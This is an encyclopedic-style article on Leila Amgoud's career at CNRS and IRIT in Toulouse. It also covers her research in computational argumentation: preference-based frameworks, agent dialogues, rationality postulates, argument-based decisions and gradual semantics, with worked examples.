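# Leila Amgoud: career and research in argumentation and explainable AI

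## Who is Leila Amgoud, and how did she become a CNRS research director?

Leila Amgoud is a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence. She is a research director at the Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique (CNRS), France's national research organisation, and works at the Institut de Recherche en Informatique de Toulouse (IRIT), a computer science institute in south-west France. Her field is computational argumentation, the mathematical study of how arguments conflict and which of them a reasoner should accept. Since about 2019 she has also used its methods to explain the decisions of AI systems.

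Computational argumentation is part of knowledge representation and reasoning, a branch of AI where researchers write knowledge in explicit symbols, such as logical formulas, and design programs that draw conclusions from them. Amgoud lists argumentation first among her interests on her home page. The others include non-monotonic reasoning (in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion), decision making, negotiation, trust and the measurement of inconsistency.

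### Arguments, attacks and extensions

An argument, in this field, is a set of premises that someone offers in support of a claim. Here are three, about a drive into town:

- A: The coast road is the shortest route, so we should take it.
- B: The radio reported a flood on the coast road, so we cannot use it.
- C: The radio report dates from last week, so it is no guide to the road today.

B counts against A, and C counts against B. Each of these relations is called an attack. The three arguments and two attacks form an argumentation framework, which can be drawn as a directed graph, C → B → A. The idea comes from Phan Minh Dung, who in 1995 defined a framework as a set of arguments together with a set of ordered pairs showing which argument attacks which. Everything else can be worked out from the graph, without knowing what the arguments are about.

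A semantics is a rule for evaluating the arguments in a framework. Dung's semantics pick out extensions, sets of arguments that a reasoner may accept together. An extension must be free of conflict, meaning that no member attacks another. It must also defend its members, meaning that if any argument attacks one of them, some member attacks that argument in return.

In the example, the set {A, B} fails because B attacks A, and {A} fails because nothing in it attacks B. The set {A, C} passes because C attacks B and nothing attacks C. The set {C} and, trivially, the empty set also pass, but Dung's main semantics add that an extension must include every argument it defends. Since C is unattacked, every extension must include it, and because C defends A, every extension must include A too. The only extension is therefore {A, C}, and the travellers take the coast road.

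In other graphs, the result can depend on the choice of semantics. Suppose C were a passing driver's claim that the road is dry now. B and C would then attack each other, and {A, C} and {B} could each defend themselves. Under the semantics that Dung called preferred, both sets are extensions. Under his more cautious grounded semantics, the only extension is the empty set, so the reasoner accepts nothing. Much of Amgoud's work concerns the grounds for choosing a semantics, including her later work with Jonathan Ben-Naim on semantics that give each argument a degree of strength.

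### From Algeria to Toulouse

Amgoud first studied engineering in Algeria, at what is now the Higher National School of Computer Science, and then moved to Paul Sabatier University in Toulouse. She received her master's degree there in 1996, according to her 2023 CV, and her doctorate in July 1999, according to her home page. Claudette Cayrol supervised her thesis, which dealt with preferences between arguments. Amgoud was publishing before she finished it, and the bibliography site csauthors.net, on its page *Leila Amgoud*, lists four conference papers from 1996 to 1998.

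She then went to the University of Liverpool as a postdoctoral researcher. In 2000 she began publishing papers on dialogue between software agents, some of them with Simon Parsons. In 2001 she joined the CNRS and returned to Toulouse, where she later worked with Henri Prade on decision making.

Unlike a university post, a CNRS post is solely for research, and teaching is optional. Amgoud does teach, and her CV mentions lectures on argumentation and on models of agent communication. The CNRS runs most of its laboratories jointly with universities, so its researchers usually work alongside university professors. IRIT is one of these joint laboratories. RNSR's *IRIT Institut de Recherche en Informatique de Toulouse* (2022), an entry in the French national register of research bodies, dates the institute to 1995 and lists about 600 members and about 100 outside collaborators. Its parent bodies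 are the CNRS and several Toulouse universities and engineering schools, and Inria, the national institute for computer science, also takes part. ENSEEIHT's *IRIT*, a page from one of those engineering schools, describes the laboratory as one of the largest joint research units in France, with 25 teams in seven departments.

In June 2009 Amgoud obtained her habilitation, again from Paul Sabatier University. The *habilitation à diriger des recherches* (HDR) is a French qualification, taken some years after the doctorate, that allows academics to supervise doctoral research. It can also lead to a professorship. A 2026 recruitment form from the Université de Toulouse pairs professorships with the habilitation and lectureships with the doctorate alone. Candidates for the habilitation submit an account of their research since the doctorate, and csauthors.net lists 62 papers by Amgoud dated 2008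 or earlier. By 2023, according to her CV, she had supervised seven doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers and 20 master's students.

### When did she become a research director?

CNRS researchers start as *chargés de recherche* and may later become *directeurs de recherche*. The title of director marks seniority and does not mean that the holder directs a laboratory. Its three grades are second class (DR2), first class (DR1) and exceptional class (DRCE). Amgoud gives her grade as DR1 in her 2023 CV and on her home page.

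Reaching that grade takes two steps. Researchers enter DR2 through an annual competition for a small number of places, in which juries rank the candidates by merit. CNRS's *Concours chercheurs 2026* (2026) lists that year's successful candidates, including eleven in the first disciplinary section, all tied for first, with two more on a reserve list. A committee of scientists later reviews the researcher's file for promotion from DR2 to DR1.

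It is unclear from the public record when Amgoud became a CNRS research director. She gives dates for her degrees and her entry to the CNRS, but neither her CV nor her home page dates her appointment as director. The usual date, 2007, comes from the authority record that French university libraries keep under her name. Librarians create such records mainly to tell authors apart, so a job title in one is weaker evidence than an appointment decision would be.

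The 2007 date for her appointment as research director comes from a single library record. It would put the appointment two years before her habilitation, the qualification that French universities ask of their professors. That order looks odd, but it is possible because the CNRS competition is separate from university recruitment. The date is also plausible because she had been at the CNRS for six years by then, and csauthors.net lists 46 of her papers up to the end of 2006. Confirming it would require a notice of the appointment from the CNRS or the official gazette. It is safe to say only that she joined the CNRS in 2001 and held the grade of DR1 by 2023.

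### Institutional posts

The administrative side of her career is better documented. These are the responsibilities that Amgoud lists in her CV, in order of starting date:

| Years | Post | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | Co-head | ADRIA, an IRIT team of about 30 people working on argumentation, decision, reasoning, uncertainty and learning |
| 2012–2016 | Member | The national committee that evaluates CNRS researchers and laboratories |
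| 2014–2019 | Member of the executive committee | CIMI, a Toulouse centre for mathematics and computer science |
| From 2016 | Member of the scientific committee | The CNRS research network on AI, known as GdR IA and later RADIA |
| 2019–2021 | Member of the scientific committee, and head of the "Acceptable AI" programme | ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute |
| From 2021 | Deputy director | IRIT |

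The national committee is the one with the most direct power over other people's careers. According to a CNRS presentation, it has 1,236 members across all its bodies. For the 2012–2016 term, a ministerial order divided the sciences into 41 sections, each with 14 elected and seven appointed members. Every section sets and publishes its own criteria for recruiting, evaluating and promoting researchers.

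Amgoud does not name her section in her CV, but the natural fit for her field was section 6, which covered the foundations of computer science. The Comité national's *Emploi du temps de la session d'automne 2013 de la section 6* (2013), a timetable for three days of meetings, lists 24 evaluations and eight researchers to confirm in permanent posts. It also lists promotion cases, with 13 for the upper grade of *chargé de recherche*, 19 for DR1 and five for the exceptional class, and schedules a second discussion of the DR1 cases. Laboratories were on the agenda too, as they were for the mathematicians. In *Nouvelles du CNRS*, Biane and Carles (2016) report that a session in October 2015 dealt with the renewal of research units and changes of their directors.

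Amgoud became deputy director of IRIT in January 2021, when Jean-Marc Pierson succeeded Michel Daydé as director. The terms of Daydé and his two remaining deputies had ended on 31 December 2020, according to RNSR. It is unclear whether Amgoud is still a deputy in 2026. A Université de Toulouse job notice from that year names Pierson as director but does not list his deputies, and Amgoud's home page, which still gives her the title, is undated.

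She also held an ANITI research chair from 2019 to 2023. UT Capitole, the Toulouse university that leads a later chair project on regulating and auditing AI, lists her as the participant from IRIT.

According to her CV, Amgoud became a fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) in 2014 and won a best paper award in 2017 at ECSQARU, a European conference on reasoning with uncertainty. EurAI is the federation of Europe's national AI societies and awards the title for contributions to the field. She does not name the winning paper, but it was probably "Evaluation of Arguments in Weighted Bipolar Graphs", her only paper from that year's conference in HAL, the French open archive.

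### Editorial and conference work

Amgoud has selected papers for conferences and worked as a journal editor. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so the people who select conference papers have about as much influence on a field as journal editors do.

She joined the editorial board of *Argument and Computation*, a specialist journal in her field, in 2010. In 2021 she became an associate editor of the *Artificial Intelligence Journal*, which covers all of AI and where she had published in 2007 and 2009. She took an editorial role at *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Board members mostly advise and review, while associate editors handle individual submissions. They choose the reviewers, weigh conflicting reports, and recommend that the journal accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes.

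Her main conference is KR, the International Conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning. In 2023 she co-chaired its track for recently published research, whose chairs choose which papers already published elsewhere will be presented. For the 2026 conference, KR's *Conference Committee* lists her as one of 43 area chairs and as an ordinary member of the committee for recently published research. An area chair oversees the reviewing of a batch of submissions, leads the reviewers' discussion and makes a recommendation to the programme chairs, who make the final decision.

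Amgoud also co-chaired the International Workshop on Non-Monotonic Reasoning, a long-running meeting where researchers often present work in progress. Her CV lists it as the nineteenth workshop, in 2019, but one of those numbers is probably a mistake. The ninth workshop took place in 2002 and the tenth in 2004, and at that pace the nineteenth would have fallen after 2019.

### Publications and citations

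Counts of Amgoud's publications vary by database. Her csauthors.net page lists at least 156 papers from 1996 to 2025. Her HAL page listed 207 documents in April 2024, even though the csauthors.net list includes several papers published after that date.

Most of the gap comes from what each database collects. HAL includes her papers for French-language meetings, her chapters in French textbooks, and papers from small workshops that the other list leaves out. It also has some duplicates, such as a 2010 paper on preference-based argumentation that two laboratories each deposited. The lower figure is the better guide to her international output, though it too counts a conference paper and its later journal version separately.

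In her 2023 CV, Amgoud reported 8,681 citations and an h-index of 47 (47 publications with at least 47 citations each), which are the latest dated figures. She took them from Google Scholar, which counts citations in theses, preprints and reports as well as in journals, and tends to give higher totals than more selective databases.

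## What did her early work add on preferences, dialogue and decisions?

Dung's frameworks treat every attack alike, so a weak argument that attacks a strong one defeats it unless a third argument defends the strong one. In her doctoral thesis, Amgoud looked for a way to also account for the strength of arguments, and her solution became the basis for her first work on dialogue. The solution had a flaw, which she and one of her doctoral students fixed a decade later.

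### Preferences, with Claudette Cayrol

Amgoud's thesis supervisor, Claudette Cayrol, was a professor at Paul Sabatier University who specialized in the logic of argumentation. Amgoud's papers listed at IRIT begin in 1996, when she, Cayrol and Daniel Le Berre compared ways of ranking arguments. In 1998 Amgoud and Cayrol added such a ranking to Dung's framework. Their preference-based argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, the attacks between them, and a preference relation showing which arguments are at least as strong as which others.

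In their 2002 journal paper *A reasoning model based on the production of acceptable arguments*, Amgoud and Cayrol define how preferences affect attacks between arguments. If argument b attacks argument a, the attack succeeds unless a is strictly preferred to b. Suppose one forecaster predicts rain and another predicts a dry day. Each forecast attacks the other, so without a preference, a reasoner using the grounded semantics accepts neither. If the reasoner prefers the rain forecast because that forecaster has the better record, only the attack on the dry forecast succeeds, and the reasoner expects rain.

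In their main application, the preferences between arguments come from the premises. The reasoner starts from a knowledge base, a set of formulas that may contradict one another, sorted into layers from most to least certain. An argument is a pair (H, h), where H is a consistent set of formulas from the base that entails the claim h, and no proper subset of H entails h. H determines the argument's rank. Under the simplest method, the weakest-link principle, an argument is only as strong as its least certain premise.

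The reasoner first accepts every argument that no attack succeeds against. It then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats this step until there are none left to add. It rejects any argument that an accepted one successfully attacks and leaves the rest in abeyance.

Amgoud and Cayrol also devised a game between two imaginary players to test whether a single argument is acceptable. The proponent puts forward the argument, and the opponent replies with any argument that successfully attacks it. The proponent must then answer with an argument that attacks the opponent's last one and is not successfully attacked by it in return, and may not repeat an argument. Amgoud and Cayrol proved that, when each argument has finitely many attackers, an argument is acceptable exactly when the proponent can answer every line of attack.

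### Dialogues, with Simon Parsons

Simon Parsons, a co-author from Amgoud's postdoctoral years, works on multi-agent systems, in which several programs (agents) each hold part of the information and have to exchange messages. An early version of her paper with Cayrol lists her address as Queen Mary and Westfield College in London, where Parsons had also worked, so she probably spent time there as well as in Liverpool.

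In *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (2002), Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud modelled dialogues between two agents that each use the argumentation system from Amgoud's thesis. Each agent has a private knowledge base and a public record of its commitments, and can reason with the other's commitments as well as its own beliefs. An agent can assert or accept a proposition, ask a question, or challenge the other agent to give its reasons, but it cannot take anything back.

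An agent's attitude determines what it may assert and what it may accept. The 2002 paper described five attitudes, and *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) added the careful attitude.

| Attitude | Governs | Condition on a proposition p |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Asserting | The agent has an argument for p |
| Careful | Asserting | It has an argument for p, and no stronger argument for not-p |
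| Thoughtful | Asserting | It has an acceptable argument for p |
| Credulous | Accepting | There is an argument for p |
| Cautious | Accepting | There is an argument for p, and the agent has no stronger argument for not-p |
| Sceptical | Accepting | There is an acceptable argument for p |

Thoughtful agents are stricter than careful ones in some cases and more permissive in others. A careful agent looks only for a stronger argument against p itself, so it may assert p even when a stronger argument undermines a premise of the argument for p, which a thoughtful agent would notice. But a thoughtful agent may assert p despite a stronger argument for not-p, if a still stronger argument defeats that one.

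In an information-seeking dialogue, one agent asks whether p is true. The other asserts p, asserts not-p or says that it cannot answer. The questioner must accept the answer if its own attitude allows, and otherwise challenge it. The other agent then gives the premises for its answer, and the questioner accepts or challenges each one by the same rule.

Suppose a sceptical agent asks another agent whether a bridge is closed. The second agent says it is and, when challenged, gives two premises: the river is above three metres, and the bridge closes at that height. The questioner has a more reliable gauge reading of two metres, so it challenges the premise about the river. The second agent has no further evidence and can only offer the premise in support of itself. The questioner still cannot accept the premise, but the rules forbid repeating a move, so it cannot challenge the premise again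 and the dialogue ends without agreement.

Parsons and colleagues proved that every information-seeking dialogue under these rules ends, whichever of the 2002 attitudes the two agents have. This is in large part because the rules ban repetition. An earlier protocol let agents interject questions at several points, and two agents could talk indefinitely. The theorem does not guarantee a good outcome, though, since a credulous questioner always ends up accepting what it hears, because the other agent can always produce some argument for its assertion.

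The model also assumes that both agents rank all beliefs in the same way, which Parsons and colleagues acknowledged was very restrictive. They called their choice of Amgoud's system "somewhat arbitrary", since any system with notions of strength and acceptability would serve. In a sequel, *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud examined how far an agent can change the result by playing tactically. Parsons and Wooldridge later returned to the system without her. In *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues*, they and Peter McBurney compared whole classes of protocol and found that the choice of protocol could change the outcome profoundly.

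### Rationality postulates, with Martin Caminada

By the mid-2000s researchers had several systems for building arguments from rules, but no agreed test of whether the conclusions made sense together. Amgoud and Martin Caminada, then at Utrecht University, proposed one in a 2005 conference paper and a longer 2007 article. Their work was part of ASPIC, a European project that combined several earlier argumentation systems. In *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, Henry Prakken, another member of the project, describes the system in their article as the first published version of the ASPIC system.

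The systems in question use two kinds of rule. A strict rule has no exceptions, while a defeasible rule holds only normally. Caminada and Amgoud's best-known example is about a man called John, who wears what looks like a wedding ring and often stays out late with his friends. The rules are:

- Defeasible: someone who wears a wedding ring is normally married.
- Defeasible: someone who often stays out late with friends is normally a bachelor.
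- Strict: a married man has a wife.
- Strict: a bachelor has no wife.

These support one argument that John has a wife and another that he has none. The two attack each other, so the reasoner accepts neither under the grounded semantics. But nothing attacks the shorter arguments that John is married and that he is a bachelor, because no rule has "not married" or "not a bachelor" as its conclusion. The reasoner therefore accepts both.

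Caminada and Amgoud's rationality postulates are axioms that rule this out. Closure requires the reasoner to accept whatever follows by strict rules from the conclusions it has accepted. Direct consistency forbids it to accept both a claim and its negation. Indirect consistency forbids such a contradiction even after the reasoner has applied all the strict rules.

John's case satisfies direct consistency, since "married" and "bachelor" are not formally negations of each other. It violates closure, because the reasoner accepts that John is married but not that he has a wife. It also violates indirect consistency, because applying the strict rules to the accepted conclusions gives both "has a wife" and "has no wife".

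One remedy is to add the contrapositive of each strict rule, so that a man with a wife is not a bachelor and a man without one is not married. The ring then supports an argument that John is not a bachelor, and the late nights support an argument that he is not married. Under the grounded semantics, the reasoner accepts only the facts it started with, which are the ring and the late nights.

Caminada and Amgoud found faults of this kind in established systems, including Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari's Defeasible Logic Programming and a system that Prakken and Giovanni Sartor had published in 1997. Prakken adds that assumption-based argumentation, in which every attack targets an assumption, does not always satisfy consistency either.

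The postulates set only a minimum, since a system could meet them by accepting almost nothing, but they have become a standard test. Prakken checked ASPIC+, the successor to the project's first system, against them, and he and Sanjay Modgil did the same for a later version that covers a wider range of logics. Modgil and Prakken had to revisit the conditions under which the consistency postulates hold in a corrigendum to their article on argumentation with preferences.

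### Repairing the preference rule, with Srdjan Vesic

The system from Amgoud's own thesis also failed the test. She worked out why with Srdjan Vesic, who was her doctoral student. The title page of his thesis, *Les systèmes d'argumentation basés sur les préférences* (Vesic, 2011), lists Amgoud and the logician Philippe Besnard as supervisors. It also lists Amgoud as a CNRS research director, so she held that rank by July 2011. Vesic later worked with Amgoud on argument strength and is now a CNRS research director at CRIL, a computer science laboratory in Lens.

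Their example is a conversation about a violin. An expert argues that the violin is expensive because Stradivari made it (a). A three-year-old says that Stradivari did not make it (b). Argument b attacks a by denying its premise, but a does not attack b, because a's conclusion is about the price. The expert's argument is much stronger, so under the 2002 rule the child's attack fails. This leaves no attacks in the graph, so the reasoner accepts both arguments, even though b denies a's premise.

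The same thing happens in a knowledge base. Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, use three formulas that cannot all be true. In everyday terms, they could be:

- It rained last night (the most certain).
- If it rained, the grass is wet.
- The grass is dry.

The last two items give an argument that it did not rain, which attacks the argument that it did. The attack fails because the rain is the most certain item. Under Dung's stable semantics, in which an extension must attack every argument outside it, the reasoner can then accept both that it rained and that it did not.

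The rule works when attacks are mutual, as with the two forecasters, because dropping one attack leaves the other in place. Making every attack mutual would not solve the problem, though. Amgoud and Besnard had shown that systems with only mutual attacks violate the consistency postulate whenever three or more formulas conflict together but no smaller group of them does, as with the rain and the grass. Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks, in which an argument's strength depends on the social value it promotes, have the same problem because they drop attacks in the same way.

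Amgoud and Vesic offered two repairs. In 2011 they kept the attacks and changed the semantics to rank whole sets of arguments and take the best sets as extensions. *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2014) changes the graph instead. If b attacks a and a is strictly preferred to b, the attack is reversed. The expert's argument now defeats the child's. The other example has two stable extensions, and both include the rain. One adds that the grass is dry and gives up the conditional, while the other keeps the conditional and concludes that the grass is wet.

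They proved that no extension of the repaired graph contains two arguments that conflicted in the original. When no two arguments are equally strong and none attacks itself, there is also exactly one stable extension. The reasoner finds it by accepting the strongest argument, discarding everything in conflict with it, and repeating with what remains. The number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of arguments.

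Reversing attacks changes nothing when no weaker argument attacks a stronger one. Suppose the extensions are {a, c} and {b, d}, with a stronger than b and c stronger than d. The first set contains the stronger argument of each pair, but the semantics does not rank it above the second. Amgoud and Vesic therefore added a step that compares the extensions and keeps the best. One of their criteria ranks a set above another if every argument found only in the other set is weaker than some argument found only in the first, which selects {a, c}.

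Modgil and Prakken proposed a different repair in *Revisiting Preferences and Argumentation*. They use the original attacks to decide which arguments conflict, and use preferences only to decide which arguments are acceptable. This also prevents a reasoner from accepting both sides of a conflict.

Souhila Kaci, Leendert van der Torre and Serena Villata object to the reversal itself. In *Preference in Abstract Argumentation* they describe a parent who forbids a child to watch television in the evening because the child has lessons. The child replies that the lessons have been cancelled. Even if the parent's original argument ranks higher, the parent needs a new one to answer the child's point. They propose to let a one-way attack stand and ignore the preference.

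They also tested the rules against six principles. One of these, extension growth, requires that adding preferences never shrink the set of arguments that belong to every extension. Reversal violates it under all four semantics they considered. Their own rule satisfies it under all but the preferred semantics, but would also let the three-year-old defeat the violin expert.

The violin and television cases have the same graph and the same preference, but the sensible answers are opposite. No rule that uses only the graph and the preferences can get both right. This supports Prakken's argument that one cannot apply preferences properly without knowing what the arguments are made of.

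In an everyday version of one of Prakken's examples, the evidence that a shop is closed is better than the evidence that it is open, and it is more certain still that today is Tuesday. One way of comparing premises ranks "the shop is closed" above "the shop is open" but below "the shop is open and today is Tuesday". Under the 2002 rule, the reasoner then accepts both that the shop is closed and that it is open and today is Tuesday. Reversing the attack would restore consistency, but the reasoner would conclude that the shop is open, against the better evidence. Reversal therefore works well only if the arguments are ranked well. Ranking them by the weakest-link principle avoids the problem, because adding a premise that is certain cannot then make an argument stronger.

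### Decisions, with Henri Prade

In 2003 Amgoud began publishing with Henri Prade, a CNRS research director at IRIT known for his work on possibility theory. They first wrote about negotiation between agents. In 2004 they turned to decisions, using a logic based on possibility theory, which can rank statements by how certain they are without assigning them probabilities. Their most general account is "Using arguments for making and explaining decisions", published in the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* in 2009.

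Deciding what to do differs from deciding what to believe. If two arguments support contradictory beliefs, at least one must be rejected. But reasons for and against taking a flat can both be sound, and a sensible person weighs them. Amgoud and Prade therefore split the decision into two steps. First, the decision maker evaluates all the arguments with a semantics such as Dung's and keeps those that survive. An argument about the facts can defeat an argument for an option, but the reverse is not allowed, since that would be wishful thinking. Then the decision maker compares the options using only the surviving arguments for and against each.

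On the drive into town, for example, the argument for the coast road, the shortest route, still holds because the flood report against it is out of date. The travellers could also take the motorway, which has a petrol station and a better surface but charges a toll.

The choice now depends on how they compare the options. If they count the arguments in favour, the motorway wins two to one. If they go by the most important argument in favour, and arriving early matters most to them, they take the coast road. They also take the coast road if they look only at the arguments against, since the only one is the motorway's toll. Amgoud and Prade call such methods decision principles, and group them by whether they use arguments on one side only, use both sides, or merge all the arguments about an option into one. The model leaves the choice of principle open, so two people who accept the same arguments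 can choose differently.

New information at the first step can reverse the choice. If the flood report dated from this morning, the argument for the coast road would fail, and the travellers would choose the motorway under either method of comparing the arguments in favour. They can also use the surviving arguments to explain their choice, saying which reasons decided it and which they had rejected.

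In his thesis, Vesic used a related model, developed by Amgoud, Yannis Dimopoulos and Pavlos Moraitis in 2008, to study how a single new argument can change the ranking of the options. He then gave such a model to each of two negotiating agents. Many researchers had claimed that exchanging arguments improves the outcome of a negotiation, but none had proved it, partly because they had not defined what a better outcome was. Vesic defined several kinds of outcome and worked out when arguing helps.

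## How does her later work measure the strength of an argument?

In her work with Cayrol and Vesic, Amgoud used preferences to add information about strength to a framework, but the result was still a choice of which arguments to accept. In 2013 she turned to semantics that compare how strong the arguments are. Her main collaborator was Jonathan Ben-Naim, a CNRS researcher at IRIT. Vesic and Dragan Doder, a logician later at Utrecht University, worked with them from 2016.

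### From accepting arguments to ranking them

In *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks* (2013), Amgoud and Ben-Naim argued that Dung's semantics rest on assumptions that suit logical reasoning better than decisions. One assumption is that a successful attack destroys its target. In their medical example, one doctor recommends surgery because the patient has cancer, and another replies that surgery will probably not help. The reply weakens the case for surgery, but the first doctor may still operate because there is a small chance it will help. Another assumption is that one successful attack does as much damage as several. But a car buyer who hears that a make's engines wear out early will think less of the car, and even less after hearing that its airbags are unreliable.

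Dung's semantics also give all accepted arguments the same status. In the example of the drive into town, the reasoner accepts both A (take the coast road) and C (the flood report is out of date), although the flood report, B, attacks A and nothing attacks C. Amgoud and Ben-Naim wanted a semantics that would rank C first, A second and B last.

They built two semantics. One gives each argument a burden number, which starts at 1. At every step, an argument's new burden is 1 plus the sum of 1/(previous burden) over its attackers, so an attacker with a high burden adds little. In the road example, C stays at 1, B rises to 2 and stays there, and A rises to 2 and then settles at 1.5. The semantics compares two arguments at the earliest step where their burdens differ and ranks the one with the lower burden higher. The order from strongest to weakest is therefore C, A, B.

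### What the axioms require

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Acceptability Semantics* (2016), Amgoud and Ben-Naim replaced rankings with degrees of strength between 0 and 1 and proposed 15 axioms for these degrees. They assumed that every argument starts with a strength of 1. In the four axioms below, Att(a) is the set of arguments that attack a, and Deg(a) is the strength of a after the semantics has accounted for those attacks.

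| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | An unattacked argument keeps its full strength | If Att(a) = ∅, then Deg(a) = 1 |
| Resilience | No attack reduces an argument to nothing | Deg(a) > 0 for every a |
| Killing | An attacker at full strength reduces its target to nothing | If some b in Att(a) has Deg(b) = 1, then Deg(a) = 0 |
| Counting | Each further attacker with any strength weakens its target more | If Deg(a) > 0, some c in Att(a) has Deg(c) > 0, and Att(b) = Att(a) ∪ {d} with Deg(d) > 0, then Deg(a) > Deg(b) |

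The axioms Resilience and Killing conflict with each other. If nothing attacks b, Maximality gives b a strength of 1, so any argument b attacks must have strength 0 under Killing and more than 0 under Resilience. Amgoud and Ben-Naim state that no semantics can satisfy both axioms, but the result needs Maximality or something like it, because a semantics that gave every argument a strength of 1/2 would satisfy both.

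Dung's semantics produce no numbers, so Amgoud and Ben-Naim converted the semantics' results into scores. An argument gets 1 if it is in every extension and 0.5 if it is in only some. If it is in none, it gets 0 when some extension attacks it and 0.3 otherwise. On this scale, the grounded, stable, preferred and complete semantics all satisfy Killing and violate Resilience and Counting. The h-categorizer, a rule that Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter published in 2001, satisfies every axiom except Killing.

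The axioms also show a fault in the stable semantics, which violates Independence, the axiom that unconnected arguments must not affect one another. Amgoud and Ben-Naim considered this axiom mandatory. Suppose someone adds an unrelated argument about the weather in Toulouse to the road example, and the new argument attacks itself. A stable extension can neither include this argument nor attack it, so the framework has no stable extension, and every argument gets 0.3, even C.

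The choice between two of the axioms, Killing and Resilience, depends on the application. Killing makes sense when a specific rule overrides a general one, and Resilience makes sense in a dialogue.

Some of the axioms together determine most of the grounded semantics. In the road example, C gets 1 by Maximality and B gets 0 by Killing. A then gets 1 because, by Neutrality, an attacker of strength 0 has no effect. With two more axioms, the same reasoning gives 1 to every argument in the grounded extension and 0 to every argument the extension attacks, but it does not determine the strengths of the remaining arguments. A full result of this kind, called a representation theorem, would show that the semantics satisfying a set of axioms are exactly the members of one described family. Amgoud and Ben-Naim named this as a goal in 2016, and Amgoud pursued it for whole classes of semantics in *Axiomatic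 Characterisations of Argumentation Semantics* (2025).

### Three rules and one example

The axioms do not specify how to weigh the number of attackers against their strength. In *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* (2017), Amgoud, Ben-Naim, Doder and Vesic let arguments start with different weights, which might reflect how certain the premises are or how reliable the source is. They introduced three rules, one of which extends Besnard and Hunter's h-categorizer to weighted arguments.

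The rules can give different results even when all weights are 1. For example, x might have one attacker, which nothing attacks, while y has two attackers, each attacked by one argument that nothing attacks.

| Rule | Strength of an argument of weight w | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted h-categorizer | w / (1 + sum of the attackers' strengths) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weighted max-based | w / (1 + strength of the strongest attacker) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
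| Weighted card-based | w / (1 + n + average strength of the attackers) | 1/3 | 3/10 |

Here n is the number of attackers with a nonzero initial weight. The attacker of x has strength 1, so x scores 1/(1 + 1) under the h-categorizer and the max-based rule, and 1/(1 + 1 + 1) under the card-based rule. Each attacker of y is in the same position as x, so it has the same strength as x. y therefore scores 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) under the h-categorizer, 1/(1 + 1/2) under the max-based rule and 1/(1 + 2 + 1/3) under the card-based rule. This means x and y tie under the h-categorizer, y is stronger under the max-based rule, and x is stronger under the card-based rule.

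Two principles from the 2013 paper distinguish the rules. Quality precedence ranks a above b if b has an attacker stronger than all of a's attackers. Cardinality precedence ranks a above b if a has fewer attackers. The two principles rank x and y in opposite orders, so no semantics can satisfy both.

When all weights are 1, the max-based rule satisfies quality precedence because only the strongest attacker counts. The card-based rule satisfies cardinality precedence because each extra attacker adds 1 to the denominator, while the average attacker strengths for any two attacked arguments differ by less than 1. The h-categorizer satisfies neither and allows what Amgoud and Ben-Naim call compensation, where many weak attacks can weaken an argument as much as a few strong ones. Of the three, only the max-based rule violates the Counting axiom, because adding a second attacker no stronger than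 the first doesn't change the argument's strength.

The burden numbers are closely related to the h-categorizer. Both x and y end with a burden of 2, the reciprocal of their h-categorizer strength. But after one step x has a burden of 2 and y has 3, so the 2013 semantics ranks x higher.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim used an example with the same graph to show that neither order is right in every case. A buyer is choosing between a red car (x) and a blue car (y), which a magazine rates equally. The red car costs 1,000 euros more. The blue car has a 50% chance of engine failure and a 50% chance of theft, each of which would cost the buyer 2,000 euros. A friend's discount on repairs slightly weakens the objection about the engine, and a low local theft rate slightly weakens the one about theft. The expected cost of the two risks is therefore a little under 2,000 euros, which makes the red car the better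 buy, but the blue car would be better if the red car cost 4,000 euros more.

Initial weights can supply some of the missing information. If the objection to the red car's price has a weight of 1/4 and everything else has a weight of 1, x scores higher than y under all three rules. If instead the two objections to the blue car have a weight of 1/4, y scores higher under the h-categorizer (4/5 against 1/2) and the max-based rule (8/9 against 1/2). Under the card-based rule, x still scores higher, with 1/3, because y has two attackers and so scores less than 1/3 unless an objection has zero weight. A user who wanted the blue car to score higher under this rule would have to change the weights of x and y rather than those of the objections.

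When arguments attack each other in a circle, the strength of each depends on the strengths of the others. *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics* (2022) describes how to calculate these strengths under the h-categorizer and the max-based rule, by starting every argument at its initial weight and applying the formula repeatedly. If two forecasters contradict each other and both their arguments start at 1, the strength of each argument goes to 1/2, 2/3, 3/5 and 5/8, and settles at about 0.62.

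*Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (2024) reports that research on weighted gradual semantics now concentrates on these three rules because they satisfy many of the properties that Amgoud, Doder and Vesic studied. In 2023 the three researchers published another family of semantics, in which the degree of compensation is a parameter.

### Similar arguments, with Victor David

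When an argument's strength depends on how many attackers it has, the same point can be counted twice. Suppose two radio stations read out the same police report of a flood on the coast road, and a newspaper reports roadworks there. The argument for taking the road has three unattacked attackers, and the h-categorizer gives it a strength of 1/4. If the two flood arguments count as one, its strength is 1/3. Under the card-based rule, the repetition lowers the strength from 1/4 to 1/5. It makes no difference under the max-based rule or Dung's semantics, where any one of these attackers is enough to determine the outcome.

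Victor David, now a researcher at Inria in Sophia Antipolis, has worked on this problem with Amgoud since 2018, sometimes with Doder as well. They first needed a measure of similarity. For logical arguments, they compared the premises and the claims separately and combined the results:

sim(A, B) = η × sim(premises of A, premises of B) + (1 − η) × sim(claim of A, claim of B)

The factor η, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the premises. If η is 1/2, two arguments that reach the same claim from unrelated premises have a similarity of 1/2. The two radio arguments share both their claim and their premises, so their similarity is 1.

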